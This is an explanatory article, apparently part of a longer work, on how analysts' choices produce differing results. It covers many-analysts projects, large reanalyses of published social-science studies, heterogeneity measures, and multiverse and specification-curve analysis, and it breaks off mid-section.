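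In one analysis, seven researchers estimated whether laws that keep children at school until 16 reduce teenage pregnancy. Their estimates ranged from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Four were negative and significant, one was positive and significant, and two were not significant. All seven researchers used much the same type of regression, but no two had the same sample size.

The two researchers with the most extreme estimates had samples of 1,664,643 and 1,640,645 women. Huntington-Klein and colleagues went through their code line by line and found no obvious difference in how they had built these samples. If both had written papers, they would probably have described their data identically. Yet when the organisers ran the same simple model on both samples, the estimates were −1.6 percentage points for one and +1.8 for the other.

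One odd number in the materials shows how such choices arise. The table of school-leaving laws listed Ohio's leaving age as 8 in 1944 and 18 in every other year, which looks like a typing error. One researcher changed the 8 to 18. The other six left it alone, although several had noticed it and thought that changing it might go against the instructions. Either decision is easy to defend, and few authors would mention it in a published paper.

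The other analysis asked whether men are more likely to work for themselves once they turn 65 and qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, since they no longer need an employer's insurance. The samples ranged from 1,628 to 156,533 observations, mainly because some researchers included men much younger or older than 65. Six of the seven estimates still fell between 2.3 and 5.0 percentage points, while the seventh was 19.1. Large differences in data preparation therefore don't always produce large differences in results, but researchers can't tell in advance whether they will.

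In both exercises, the standard deviation of the estimates was three to four times the average standard error, though these ratios are rough because each exercise had only seven researchers. The study also does not show how much of the spread came from cleaning and how much from modelling. For the schooling question, Huntington-Klein and colleagues report that giving everyone the same model would remove 84% of the variation, and giving everyone the same data 83%. However, the estimates they print imply a reduction of only about 12% in each case. It seems that both sources mattered and that standardising only one would have reduced the spread little.

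The usual remedies for p-hacking don't help much here. As in the red-card study, the researchers could have preregistered different plans. Publishing the code lets others check it, but a reader who works through hundreds of lines will look for mistakes and pass over reasonable choices. Many journals also accept code that starts from a partly processed file, which leaves out the steps that matter most. Huntington-Klein and Portner want journals to require the cleaning code too, and researchers to test whether different cleaning decisions would have changed the result.

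### What feedback changed

Reviewers might catch some of these problems before publication. In the finance project, each team first received comments from two anonymous evaluators and could revise its analysis. It then saw the five highest-rated papers, without their authors' names, and could revise again. Finally, it could submit any estimates it liked, without code to produce them, which let teams adopt the results of a method they thought was better but could not program themselves.

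Over the whole process, the nonstandard error fell by an average of 47.2%. The width of the middle 80% of estimates, which is more sensitive to outliers, fell by 68.2%. The organisers conclude that feedback reduces disagreement, and that published research probably varies less than the teams' first attempts because it goes through more feedback.

The timing suggests that the middle 80% of the estimates and the middle half narrowed for different reasons. Bosch-Rosa and Kassner's regression results imply that about 60% of the narrowing in the middle 80% came straight after the evaluators' comments, as one would expect if the evaluators were catching mistakes such as a trend of several thousand percent a year. Only about 28% of the narrowing in the middle half came at that point, and the other 72% came after the teams had seen the five top-rated papers. Most of the changes at individual steps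 were not statistically significant, so this breakdown is only suggestive.

Evaluators' feedback can make estimates more accurate by removing errors, but it can also make them more alike by drawing teams towards a highly rated paper, which is an improvement only if that paper is right. Nobody knows the true trends, so the project cannot establish which effect occurred. For the realised spread, feedback moved the median from no change to a fall of 2.3% a year, so it changed the teams' collective answer as well as their level of agreement. In the variance formula, conformity reduces the between-team variance but leaves any shared bias unchanged.

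The teams' estimates of the clients' share of volume moved slightly further apart after feedback, with the nonstandard error rising from 1.2% to 1.7%. Yet more teams came to agree that the share had declined. At the start, no more than half could have reported a significant decline even by the usual standard. By the end, 123 of the 164 teams reported one by a stricter standard.

The finance project also had no comparison group that revised its work without feedback, so some of the convergence may reflect extra time. The Many-Economists Project had such a group. After each round, the organisers randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review one another's work in pairs, while the rest had no peer review. In the next round, estimates varied about as much among reviewed researchers as among unreviewed ones.

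Reviewing pairs moved closer together after the free round, but this looks more like chance differences evening out than like people learning from their reviewers. The average gap between the two members of a pair fell from 8.8 to 5.9 percentage points, while the gap between unreviewed researchers rose from 4.0 to 6.3. Both groups ended up near 6, and the reviewing pairs had started more than twice as far apart, before anyone had read a review. After the set-design round, the gap shrank more among unreviewed researchers.

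This is a weak test of peer review as journals practise it. The reviewers were fellow participants who could not require changes. Fewer than 30 researchers per round chose to revise their work, and nobody saw highly rated papers to imitate.

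## Reanalysis of 210 published social-science studies

The organisers of the projects described so far chose the questions and datasets themselves, and they may have chosen ones that give analysts unusual freedom. Few people would recruit 70 teams to study data that allow only one sensible analysis. If these cases are extreme, ordinary published research could be much more robust than they suggest.

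Two papers published in *Nature* on the same day in April 2026 re-examined published studies. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 new analyses of 100 studies from across these fields. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports checks of 110 articles.

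### One hundred claims, five analysts each

Aczel and colleagues took their studies from the 600 articles that SCORE, a programme that checks published claims, had sampled at random from those published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They dropped a study if they could not get its data, if an attempt to reproduce the original result had failed, or if they could not tie a claim in the article to a single test result. The remaining studies are probably clearer and more careful than average, so the results may make the literature look better than it is.

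Each of the 100 claims rested on a statistically significant result. At least five researchers, each working alone, analysed the data behind each claim, and 457 took part in all. Whatever they found, they received $100 per reanalysis if they met the grant's deadline, and co-authorship if their work passed a review by peers.

The reanalysts also saw the original article. The organisers considered hiding its methods, but many articles mix theory and analysis so closely that doing so might have removed information the reanalysts needed. Seeing the article may have drawn some towards the original analysis, while others may have wanted to find something new.

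Each analyst first analysed the data however they liked and stated whether the results supported the claim. They then produced one statistical result under a few constraints, such as which participants to exclude, so that the organisers could compare it with a particular result in the article.

### How close the new estimates came

The organisers converted the results of the second task to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. In the tutoring example, d is 0.14. Before the project began, they had decided to count a new estimate as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original, or 0.75 marks in that example.

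Of the 396 estimates that could be compared, 34% met this standard, and 57% met a looser one that allowed a difference of up to 0.20. All the reanalyses of a study met the stricter standard in 5 of 95 studies and the looser one in 23%.

The stricter standard is demanding because 0.05 is only about a third of the standard error of d in an experiment with two groups of 100 people, which is about 0.14. The looser standard is too generous for small effects, because the tutoring effect of 0.14 would count as the same result as an effect of zero.

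The 34% also understates how much the reanalysts agreed with one another, because the organisers compared each estimate with the original. The median d was 0.43 in the original articles and 0.35 in the reanalyses. If five reanalysts all got 0.35 for a study that reported 0.43, they would agree perfectly with one another, but all five would count as different from the original. Converting the results to d may also add apparent disagreement. The organisers mostly calculated d from test statistics, which depend on the standard error as well as the estimate, so two analysts with the same estimate but different standard errors could get different values of d.

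Aczel and colleagues suggest that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The selection of significant claims could also produce the gap, even if no analyst was biased. Estimates that happen to be high are more likely to be significant, so a collection of significant results will tend to exaggerate effects, while a reanalysis does not have to be significant to be included. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce or remove the gap but do little about the spread.

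### Why 34% of claims becomes 80%

Aczel and colleagues report that, on the first task, 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% (11 reanalyses) found the opposite effect.

The paper also counts claims instead of analyses, and the result depends on how much agreement is required. Of the 100 claims, 34 had the support of every reanalyst who tested them, and 80 had the support of more than half. (This 34% is different from the share of estimates within 0.05 of the original.) Requiring more than 80% agreement gives 39 claims, only slightly more than requiring unanimity, because most claims had five reanalysts and four out of five is exactly 80%, just short of the threshold.

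If every reanalyst had the same 74% chance of supporting any claim, 22% of claims (0.74⁵) would have the support of all five reanalysts, and 89% would have the support of at least three. The actual figures were 34% and 80%, so more claims than expected had unanimous support, and more lacked majority support. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in some claims rather than spread evenly.

Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of analysts grows. If each analyst independently has a 90% chance of supporting a claim, five will all support it 59% of the time, but twenty will do so only 12% of the time. The 34% figure would probably have been lower with more reanalysts per claim, even if the studies were just as robust. The 74% figure doesn't depend on the number of analysts in this way, so it is the better summary.

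### Experiments held up better

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets which treatment, usually at random. In an observational study, they analyse differences that arose without their intervention. The tutoring example is observational because pupils chose whether to sign up. If the city had drawn lots for places, the two groups would have been similar on average from the start, and the analyst would have had less need to choose control variables.

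Aczel and colleagues found the difference one would expect:

| | 36 experimental studies | 64 observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 44% | 28% |
| Reanalyses with the same conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| Claims that all reanalysts supported | 47% | 27% |

Even so, in more than half of the experiments, at least one reanalyst got results that did not support the claim. Neither sample size nor how reanalysts rated their own expertise made a visible difference. Analyses that peers rated as high quality did not agree more with the original articles than those rated as medium quality. The peers read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check the code, so some of the disagreement may come from programming mistakes.

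About 26% of these reanalyses did not support the original claim. In the red-card study, 31% of teams found no significant effect, and in NARPS an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. Disagreement about whether an effect exists therefore seems to be common in ordinary research too. But significant effects in opposite directions, as in the immigration study, look unusual, so the objection that the famous cases are extreme is partly right.

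### Checking 110 recent articles

Brodeur and colleagues ran their project through the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. They studied articles from 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of the reports came from one-day events called "replication games". Small teams pick an article from a shortlist about three weeks before the event. The teams had the original code and could change it in any reasonable way.

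More than 85% of the claims were reproducible from the original data and code. This is a high rate, but nine of the 12 journals already run such a check before publication. Reproducible code can still be wrong, and the teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 articles, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment variable. They probably missed others, because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

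To measure robustness, Brodeur and colleagues took estimates that were originally significant at the 0.05 level and counted how many stayed significant in the same direction after a change to the analysis. The overall rate was 72%. Some tests involved more than one type of change, so the categories overlap:

| What the team changed | Tests | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
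| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Method of computing uncertainty | 121 | 74% |
| Weights | 66 | 74% |
| Sample | 966 | 64% |
| Outcome variable | 96 | 45% |

Changing the sample weakened the results more than changing the control variables did. This fits the Many-Economists Project, in which researchers' estimates moved closer together once they all had the same clean data.

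The 45% for outcome variables should be read with more caution because it comes from only 96 tests, all in economics, and many of them may belong to the same few articles. Changing the outcome can also change the estimand. If an analyst of the tutoring data replaced exam marks with a pass or fail, the new analysis would measure only whether tutoring gets pupils over the pass mark, and would miss any improvement elsewhere on the scale. Morris, who holds that a useful sensitivity analysis must keep the same estimand, might not count this as a test of the original result. The same concern applies to Aczel and colleagues' first task, since the organisers worded the claims in general terms. They consider vague claims a plausible source of disagreement but could not test this.

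The median new estimate was 99% of the published one, so a general shrinking of effects does not explain the loss of significance. Individual estimates often changed more, with 16% at least doubling, 9% falling to half or less, and 6% changing direction. Many published results were also only just significant, and such results can lose their significance after a very small change. Brodeur and colleagues found that test statistics in the original articles were bunched immediately above the threshold, which they take as strong evidence of publication bias. They found no such bunching in the reanalyses.

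A few heavily tested articles do not appear to have determined the overall rate of lost significance. The teams ran about 60 tests per article on average and as many as 421 for one, but the average article lost significance in 29% of its tests, close to the overall rate. Only three articles lost all their significant results, and very few lost none.

Brodeur and colleagues then ran a small many-analysts study on their own database, asking six teams which characteristics were associated with robustness. Most clearly, reproducers with more coding experience found lower robustness rates. The organisers suggest that experienced people are better at detecting fragile results. If so, the true rate may be below 72%, since about half of the reproducers were graduate students. Experienced teams may instead have made bolder changes to the analyses, in which case the rate would depend on how hard people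 try to break a result.

### Why the two sets of figures don't combine

It is tempting to merge the two projects into one sample of 210 studies, especially since 74% and 72% are nearly the same. But the percentages measure different things:

| | Aczel and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2009–2018, many fields | 2022–2023, two fields, leading journals |
| Selection | Random sample, then exclusions | Mostly chosen by teams from shortlists |
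| Starting point | A claim, the data and the article | The authors' own data and code |
| What they counted | One conclusion per analyst | Every comparable test |
| What counted as agreement | The analyst judged that the data supported the claim | p below 0.05 in the same direction |

The starting point probably matters most. A team that adds one control variable to the original code keeps all the other choices, so its result should usually stay close to the original. A reanalyst who starts from the claim may make a dozen choices differently. But that reanalyst could also run several analyses and weigh them before reaching a conclusion, whereas Brodeur and colleagues counted every test separately. These differences push the percentages in opposite directions, and no article was in both projects, so nobody can tell how large each effect is.

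The incentives also differed. Aczel and colleagues asked for each analyst's best answer, while Brodeur and colleagues asked teams to test an existing result, which a team might find more rewarding to overturn than to confirm. The Institute for Replication told teams that overturning results was not the goal, and only 3.6% said they had picked an article because they doubted its main results. Reproducers also became co-authors. More than 40% came away with a better opinion of their discipline, and about 5% with a worse one.

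Both headline figures also lose information by sorting results into categories, as all tallies do. Aczel and colleagues' 24% combines reanalysts who found evidence against an effect with those who could not tell. In Brodeur and colleagues' 72%, a result whose p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a failure. Their effect-size figures are more informative, but one paper reports them in standard deviations and the other as a percentage of the published effect.

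### Analysts compared with populations and designs

The analysis is only one thing that could have been different about a study. Researchers could also have recruited other people or designed another experiment. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) compared these sources of variation using a heterogeneity factor, H:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across populations, designs or analyses. A researcher would have to multiply the standard error by H to include this extra variation. An H of 1 means there is no extra variation, and an H of 2 means the usual confidence interval should be twice as wide.

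| Source of variation | Estimates of H | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 70, from 13 papers | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 |
| Designs | 11, from 2 papers | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 |
| Analyses | 5, from 3 papers | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 |

An H of 2 would make significant results much less reliable. Suppose 30% of tested hypotheses are true, and a study of a true one has a 90% chance of a significant result. Among 1,000 hypotheses, 270 of the 300 true ones and 35 of the 700 false ones would then produce significant results, so 88.5% of significant results would be correct. If H is 2, the estimates vary twice as much as the researchers think. About 33% of false hypotheses then reach significance instead of 5%, and about 74% of true ones do instead of 90%. The share of significant results that are correct falls to 49%.

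The evidence that analysts matter more than populations is weaker than it looks from the medians. All five estimates for analyses come from many-analysts studies of the kind the opening objection was about. The highest, 12.69 from the red-card study, falls to 2.72 without two outlying teams. The teams in each study also analyzed the same data, which violates an assumption of the method and, according to Holzmeister and colleagues, makes it underestimate the variation.

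H also depends on sample size. If different analyses of the tutoring data varied with a τ of 0.5 marks, H would be 1.12 with the example's standard error of 1.00. With a hundred times as many pupils, the standard error would fall to 0.10 and H would rise to 5.1, even though the analysts disagreed no more than before. Comparing τ itself, in standard deviations, would be fairer. The median τ was 0.06 for populations and 0.23 for designs, but Holzmeister and colleagues had no comparable figure for analyses.

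The low figure for populations is also open to dispute. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson reply in *measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers sample. Holzmeister and colleagues had acknowledged this, since most of their data came from university students in Western countries.

The figure for designs has better support. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned participants to 45 experimental designs that different researchers had proposed for the same question. Even when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way, the variance of the results was about 3.7 times what sampling error alone would predict (H = 1.92), so agreeing on how to analyse data would not remove this variation.

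Holzmeister and colleagues say that a cautious reading of their results would mean roughly doubling the standard error, but they think it is too early to recommend a fixed multiplier. The earlier cases support waiting, because differences between analysts would add only about a fifth to the uncertainty for the red-card teams that clearly studied discrimination, but would about double it for the finance teams' estimates of market efficiency.

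### Running and summarising a many-analysts study

Aczel and colleagues' 2021 consensus-based guidance for organisers of many-analysts studies covers the whole process, from recruiting analysts to reporting results. Holzmeister and colleagues concentrate on the statistics and recommend reporting H along with the ratio of the spread of estimates to the average standard error. They also recommend having a procedure for deciding which analyses are legitimate, because a few outliers can dominate the result.

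They also want organisers to combine the teams' results into a single test. The simplest option is to average the teams' z-values. A more complete one is to resample both the data and the teams many times and measure how much the average estimate varies. This accounts for uncertainty from both the data and the teams, and for the correlation between the teams' errors.

A better design would avoid the problem of shared data by splitting a dataset at random and giving each analyst a different part. The sampling errors would then be independent, and the standard formulas would apply. Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no project that had done this. The dataset would have to be very large, since each analyst would have only a fraction of it.

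A single estimate from each team also leaves out much of what the team learned. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, point out that this practice rests on the assumptions that the teams' methods are similar enough for a common measure and that the teams do not object to the data or the research design. In the red-card study, Molden's objection to the use of club and league appears only in a footnote.

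Their remedy is an 18-item questionnaire, which they developed over three rounds of ratings by 37 experts. Eight items cover the evidence, such as whether the effect held across the team's own analyses and whether it was large enough to matter in practice. The other ten cover concerns such as missing variables or unreliable measures. Teams should answer after submitting their conclusions but before seeing anyone else's, so that the answers remain independent.

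Sarafoglou and colleagues tried an early version of the questionnaire on a project in which 120 teams had tested whether religious people report higher well-being. All but three teams had found a clearly positive association. But teams that had compared subgroups or different aspects of well-being were relatively sceptical that the effect was consistent, and some teams doubted that the survey measured religiosity in the same way in every country. Only 42 teams replied, about a year after the project ended, so their answers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a summary of what all the analysts thought.

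## Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

About thirty years after Leamer asked economists to report how their results depended on their assumptions, psychologists developed two standard ways of doing so, multiverse analysis and the specification curve. The specification curve plots the estimates from all the specifications in order of size, shows which choices produced each one, and adds a statistical test of the whole set.

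### One study turned into 210 datasets

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They applied it to the study of fertility and voting that Gelman and Loken had discussed, in which Kristina Durante and colleagues surveyed 275 women and then another 502. Durante and colleagues reported that at a fertile point in their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The second survey showed a similar split in social attitudes and in support for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney.

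Steegen et al. identified five choices in how to turn the questionnaires into the finished dataset. Where they could, they took the options for each choice from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so the original team would probably have accepted them.

| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile and infertile days | days 7–14 against 17–25; four other pairs of ranges | 5 |
| Start of the next period | from the computed cycle length; from the reported length; the woman's own forecast (second survey only) | 2 or 3 |
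| Women "dating or involved with only one partner" | count as single; count as in a relationship; drop | 3 |
| Irregular cycles | keep everyone; drop by computed length; drop by reported length | 3 |
| Women unsure of their dates | keep; drop | 2 |

The options multiply to 180 combinations for the first survey and 270 for the second. In each survey, 60 of these contradict themselves, for example by using a woman's reported cycle length to exclude her but her computed length to date her cycle. That leaves 120 and 210 datasets. Steegen et al. ran the original test on every one:

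| Outcome | Original p-value | Datasets with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Campaign donation | 0.002 | 57% |
| Economic attitudes | not significant | 8% |

The result for religiosity in the first survey was significant in only 7 of 120 datasets, about the share expected by chance. Steegen et al. considered it too fragile to take seriously. For the four outcomes that were significant in about half the datasets, they recommended reserving judgement unless there were good reasons to prefer certain options.

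Steegen et al. also printed the p-values in a grid, which lets a reader find the choices that matter. For social attitudes, the result was almost always significant when women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, and almost never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the number of datasets to 40 and 70. Steegen et al. call such improvements "deflating the multiverse". Preregistration does not deflate it, because readers still see the result of only one set of choices.

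Like other tallies of significance, the grid omits the estimated effects. An option that drops many women from the sample can raise the p-value without changing the estimated effect. Rohrer and colleagues, who include one of the 2016 paper's co-authors, explain that the aim was to show what Durante's team might have reported in a field that relied on p-values, not to find the best way of weighing the evidence.

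Steegen et al. offered no formal test, but they suggested averaging the p-values and interpreted the average as the p-value of a preregistered study with randomly chosen options. The usual 0.05 threshold does not suit this average, because if there were no effect and the specifications were unrelated, the average would nearly always be close to 0.5.

### Hurricanes with women's names

In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) presented the specification curve together with a test for the whole set of results. They demonstrated the method on a 2014 claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less. The journal that published the claim later printed four critical letters, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect disappeared.

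A specification curve should include only specifications that are sensible tests of the hypothesis, that the researcher expects to be statistically valid, and that are not redundant. For example, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm differs so little from adding 1.1 that only one of the two belongs in the set.

For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues considered which storms to exclude, how to measure a name's femininity, which type of regression to run, how to control for the year, and how the name might affect deaths. The original team had excluded Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416) as outliers. It had also tested whether a feminine name mattered more in storms that did more damage, although its stated hypothesis was only that feminine names led to more deaths. Combining the options for each choice produced 1,728 specifications.

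*Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, reports estimates ranging from about 1 fewer death for a hurricane with a feminine name to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction but only 37 were significant. Even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, almost any other change made the effect non-significant. Readers could therefore see that the finding was fragile without settling the dispute in the letters.

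### How to read the curve

Suppose the city in the tutoring example had assigned places by lottery, and the analyst has three choices to make, with two options each. The table below shows this small multiverse with eight invented estimates, each with a standard error of 1.0 mark.

| Specification | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (marks) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
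| Keep all pupils | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Drop pupils who changed school | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Mark on the whole exam | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Mark on the tutored topics | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Ordinary regression | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Compare within schools | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |

On a real specification curve, the estimates are points that rise from left to right, usually shown with confidence intervals or coloured by significance. The dots below each point show which options produced it. If the dots for an option are spread evenly along their row, that choice matters little. Here the dots for keeping or dropping pupils alternate, and the choice moves the estimate by only 0.2 marks. The dots for the exam mark fall into two blocks, and the estimate jumps from 1.4 to 2.2 between them.

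Given that jump, the analyst should ask whether the two marks measure the same thing. Tutoring may well help more with the topics the tutors taught than with the whole exam. If so, the curve combines two estimands.

Dots for all 1,728 specifications would be unreadable, so Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. Negative estimates required an unusual combination of choices, such as using the logarithm of damage without controlling for the year. Their 2020 supplement also shows how common each option is along the curve. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not control for the year, compared with about a fifth near the median. The same kind of plot can show how a model's safety score changes with the instructions given to an AI judge, a language model that grades the model's answers.

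### Testing the whole curve

The joint test asks how surprising the entire curve would be if the true effect were zero. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number that summarises the curve. It can be the median estimate, the number of significant estimates in the more common direction, or a combined z-value, Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K, where K is the number of specifications.
2. Create data in which the null hypothesis holds. In the lottery version of the tutoring example, the analyst keeps every pupil's record but reassigns the tutoring places at random. Any remaining link between places and marks is then a coincidence.
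3. Run all eight specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

Shuffling suits data from randomized experiments. If pupils chose whether to sign up for tutoring, the analyst can instead subtract the estimated effect from the tutored pupils' marks, draw new samples from the adjusted data, and rerun the specifications on those samples.

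Suppose the analyst shuffles the tutoring data 1,000 times. These invented counts are roughly what one would expect if the estimates from any two specifications had a correlation of 0.8:

| Summary | Real data | Shuffles at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.8 marks | 49 | 0.049 |
| Significant estimates in one direction | 4 of 8 | 38 | 0.038 |
| Combined z | 5.1 | 47 | 0.047 |

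The eight specifications are far from independent because they use mostly the same pupils and the same exam. If the lottery gives more places to strong pupils by chance, all eight estimates rise together. In roughly half of the shuffled datasets, all eight would have the same sign. Treating the specifications as independent would give a combined z of 5.1 and a p-value below one in a million. But a single specification with a z-value of 1.8 has a p-value of 0.07, and running seven more adds very little evidence. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues found the same problem when they pooled brain maps from one set of scans. Shuffling solves it without a formula because the shuffled curves contain the same overlap as the real one.

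None of the three results for the hurricane data was statistically significant. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of 500 shuffled datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The p-value for the median estimate was 0.46. Although 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates had the same sign, the p-value for that agreement was 0.16.

Simonsohn and colleagues also applied the test to an experiment in which economists had sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with distinctively Black names received fewer replies in all 90 specifications, with a median gap of 3.1 percentage points, and the gap was significant in 85 of them. The p-values for the median and for the number of significant results were below 0.002, but the p-value for all 90 estimates having the same sign was 0.125. Since Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, about a quarter of the shuffled datasets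 must also have produced estimates that all had the same sign.

The experiment's other claim, that applicants with Black names gained less from a better CV, had p-values of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.16, depending on which summary of the curve was used. The summary is therefore another analytic choice, and a researcher who reports only the most favourable one reintroduces the problem of selective reporting.

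Shuffling also assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, but for about 25 years before 1979, Atlantic hurricanes had only women's names. (The 2020 supplement says men's, apparently by mistake.) If older storms killed more people because warnings were worse, feminine names would be linked to more deaths even if names had no effect. This probably does not affect the conclusion, because the bias would favour the original claim and the test still found no support for it.

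The joint test can remain valid even when individual specifications rest on false assumptions. In a simulation with no true effect, Simonsohn and colleagues used a type of regression that did not suit the data, and each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test gave one about 5% of the time, because the shuffled or resampled data it uses for comparison violated the same assumptions.

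But a significant joint test means only that the curve would be unlikely if there were no association. It doesn't identify which specifications are right or rule out a bias they share. If keen pupils had signed up for tutoring and the data contained no measure of keenness, every specification could show a gap and the test could reject the null hypothesis even if tutoring did nothing. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that researchers will always interpret the single p-value in this limited way.

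Statisticians have since proposed other approaches, which *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) reviews before reanalysing the hurricane data. One gives specifications different weights. Another tests the specifications both individually and as a set, correcting for the number of tests. A third checks how well each model predicts the data and discards those that predict it poorly.

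### When bad specifications hide an effect

Both methods depend on every included specification being defensible. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, showed how badly things can go when that is false. They sort forks into three types:

- At an equivalent fork, there is good reason to expect the options to measure the same effect about equally well, so the choice is arbitrary. These forks belong in a multiverse.
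- At a non-equivalent fork, some options are better than others. The worse ones should stay out.
- At an uncertain fork, the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is right. The analyst should run a separate multiverse for each and treat the results as exploratory.

Options can fail to be equivalent in several ways. One questionnaire may measure a trait much less accurately than another. Different control variables can change which effect an analysis estimates. An exclusion rule can leave so few people that the estimate becomes very imprecise. In one study that Del Giudice and Gangestad cite, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on the exclusion rule.

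They illustrated the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which each standard deviation increase in inflammation directly raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. The data included four blood markers of inflammation, one of them nearly useless, as well as fatigue. Because inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, fatigue is a collider, and controlling for it distorts the estimate.

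An analyst who treated every choice as arbitrary would have 1,216 specifications, from 19 ways to combine the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. Most readers would conclude that inflammation had no reliable effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then considered each analytic decision in turn. They used only combined measures of at least three markers, always removed outliers, and kept the control variables that the causal assumptions required. Six specifications remained, and all gave significant estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. The estimates were below 0.20 only because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly.

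The analyst in this example has to know that fatigue is a collider. If inflammation instead caused fatigue, which in turn caused depression, fatigue would be a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and an analyst interested in the direct effect should control for it. The six specifications that do so had a median of −0.02, so the estimates of 0.15 would greatly exaggerate the direct effect. Controlling for fatigue can therefore hide a real effect or remove a spurious one, depending on which account is true. No test of fit could distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same pattern of correlations.

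Specifications with unjustified options also multiply quickly. If each of five forks has two options and only one is sound, 1 in 32 specifications is sound throughout. If each fork has three options and only one is sound, the share falls to 1 in 243.

### Who decides what is defensible

These distinctions are easier to draw in a simulation than in practice. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain forks to be common because social scientists often don't know what causes what. They also point out that, without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result. A team could also leave an unfavorable multiverse analysis out of its paper, as researchers sometimes do with ordinary robustness checks.

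Simonsohn and colleagues accept that the choice of specifications is subjective and believe that only experts can make it. They respond that researchers can preregister the entire curve, and that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one. They also argue that if two researchers accept much the same specifications but report different ones, their curves will agree. If the two accept different specifications, comparing the curves at least shows them that their dispute is about theory or method.

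In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve on three large surveys and concluded that any association between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices and ran their own curve on the same surveys in 2022. They found a substantial negative association between girls' use of social media and their well-being.

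Measurement may have been part of the problem. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that more than 15,000 of the measures in the 2019 analysis used only a few items from longer questionnaires. For one 25-item questionnaire, about 80% of the variation in the full score reflects real differences between people, but they estimate that this falls to 14% for a single item. Noisy measures generally shrink associations towards zero, so a curve full of them tends to show small effects. This supports Twenge and colleagues' decision to question the original specifications, but it does not show that their own were free of problems.

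Political scientists had a similar argument in 2025. Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas produced 3.6 billion estimates on four topics and found that even the direction of many well-studied effects depended on the model. The choice of sample and outcome mattered more than the choice of control variables, as it did in Brodeur and colleagues' checks of published articles. Auspurg, who had reanalysed the red-card data with Brüderl, replied that a few thoughtful models are better than billions. By her rules, only 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications for one of the applications were justified. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about what is justified, and that leaving out a control variable can cause as much bias as including a bad one.

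Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, argues that both sides are partly right. Researchers can write down rules for samples and measures, but they can't tell from the data alone whether a control variable is a cause or a consequence of what they are studying. Okubo proposes drawing each plausible account as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, then running only the specifications that graph permits and reporting each graph's results separately. Del Giudice and Gangestad, among others, had already suggested separate multiverses. Okubo adds a way to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of graph, and software that finds all the permitted specifications.

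Three reanalyses show why the separation is useful:

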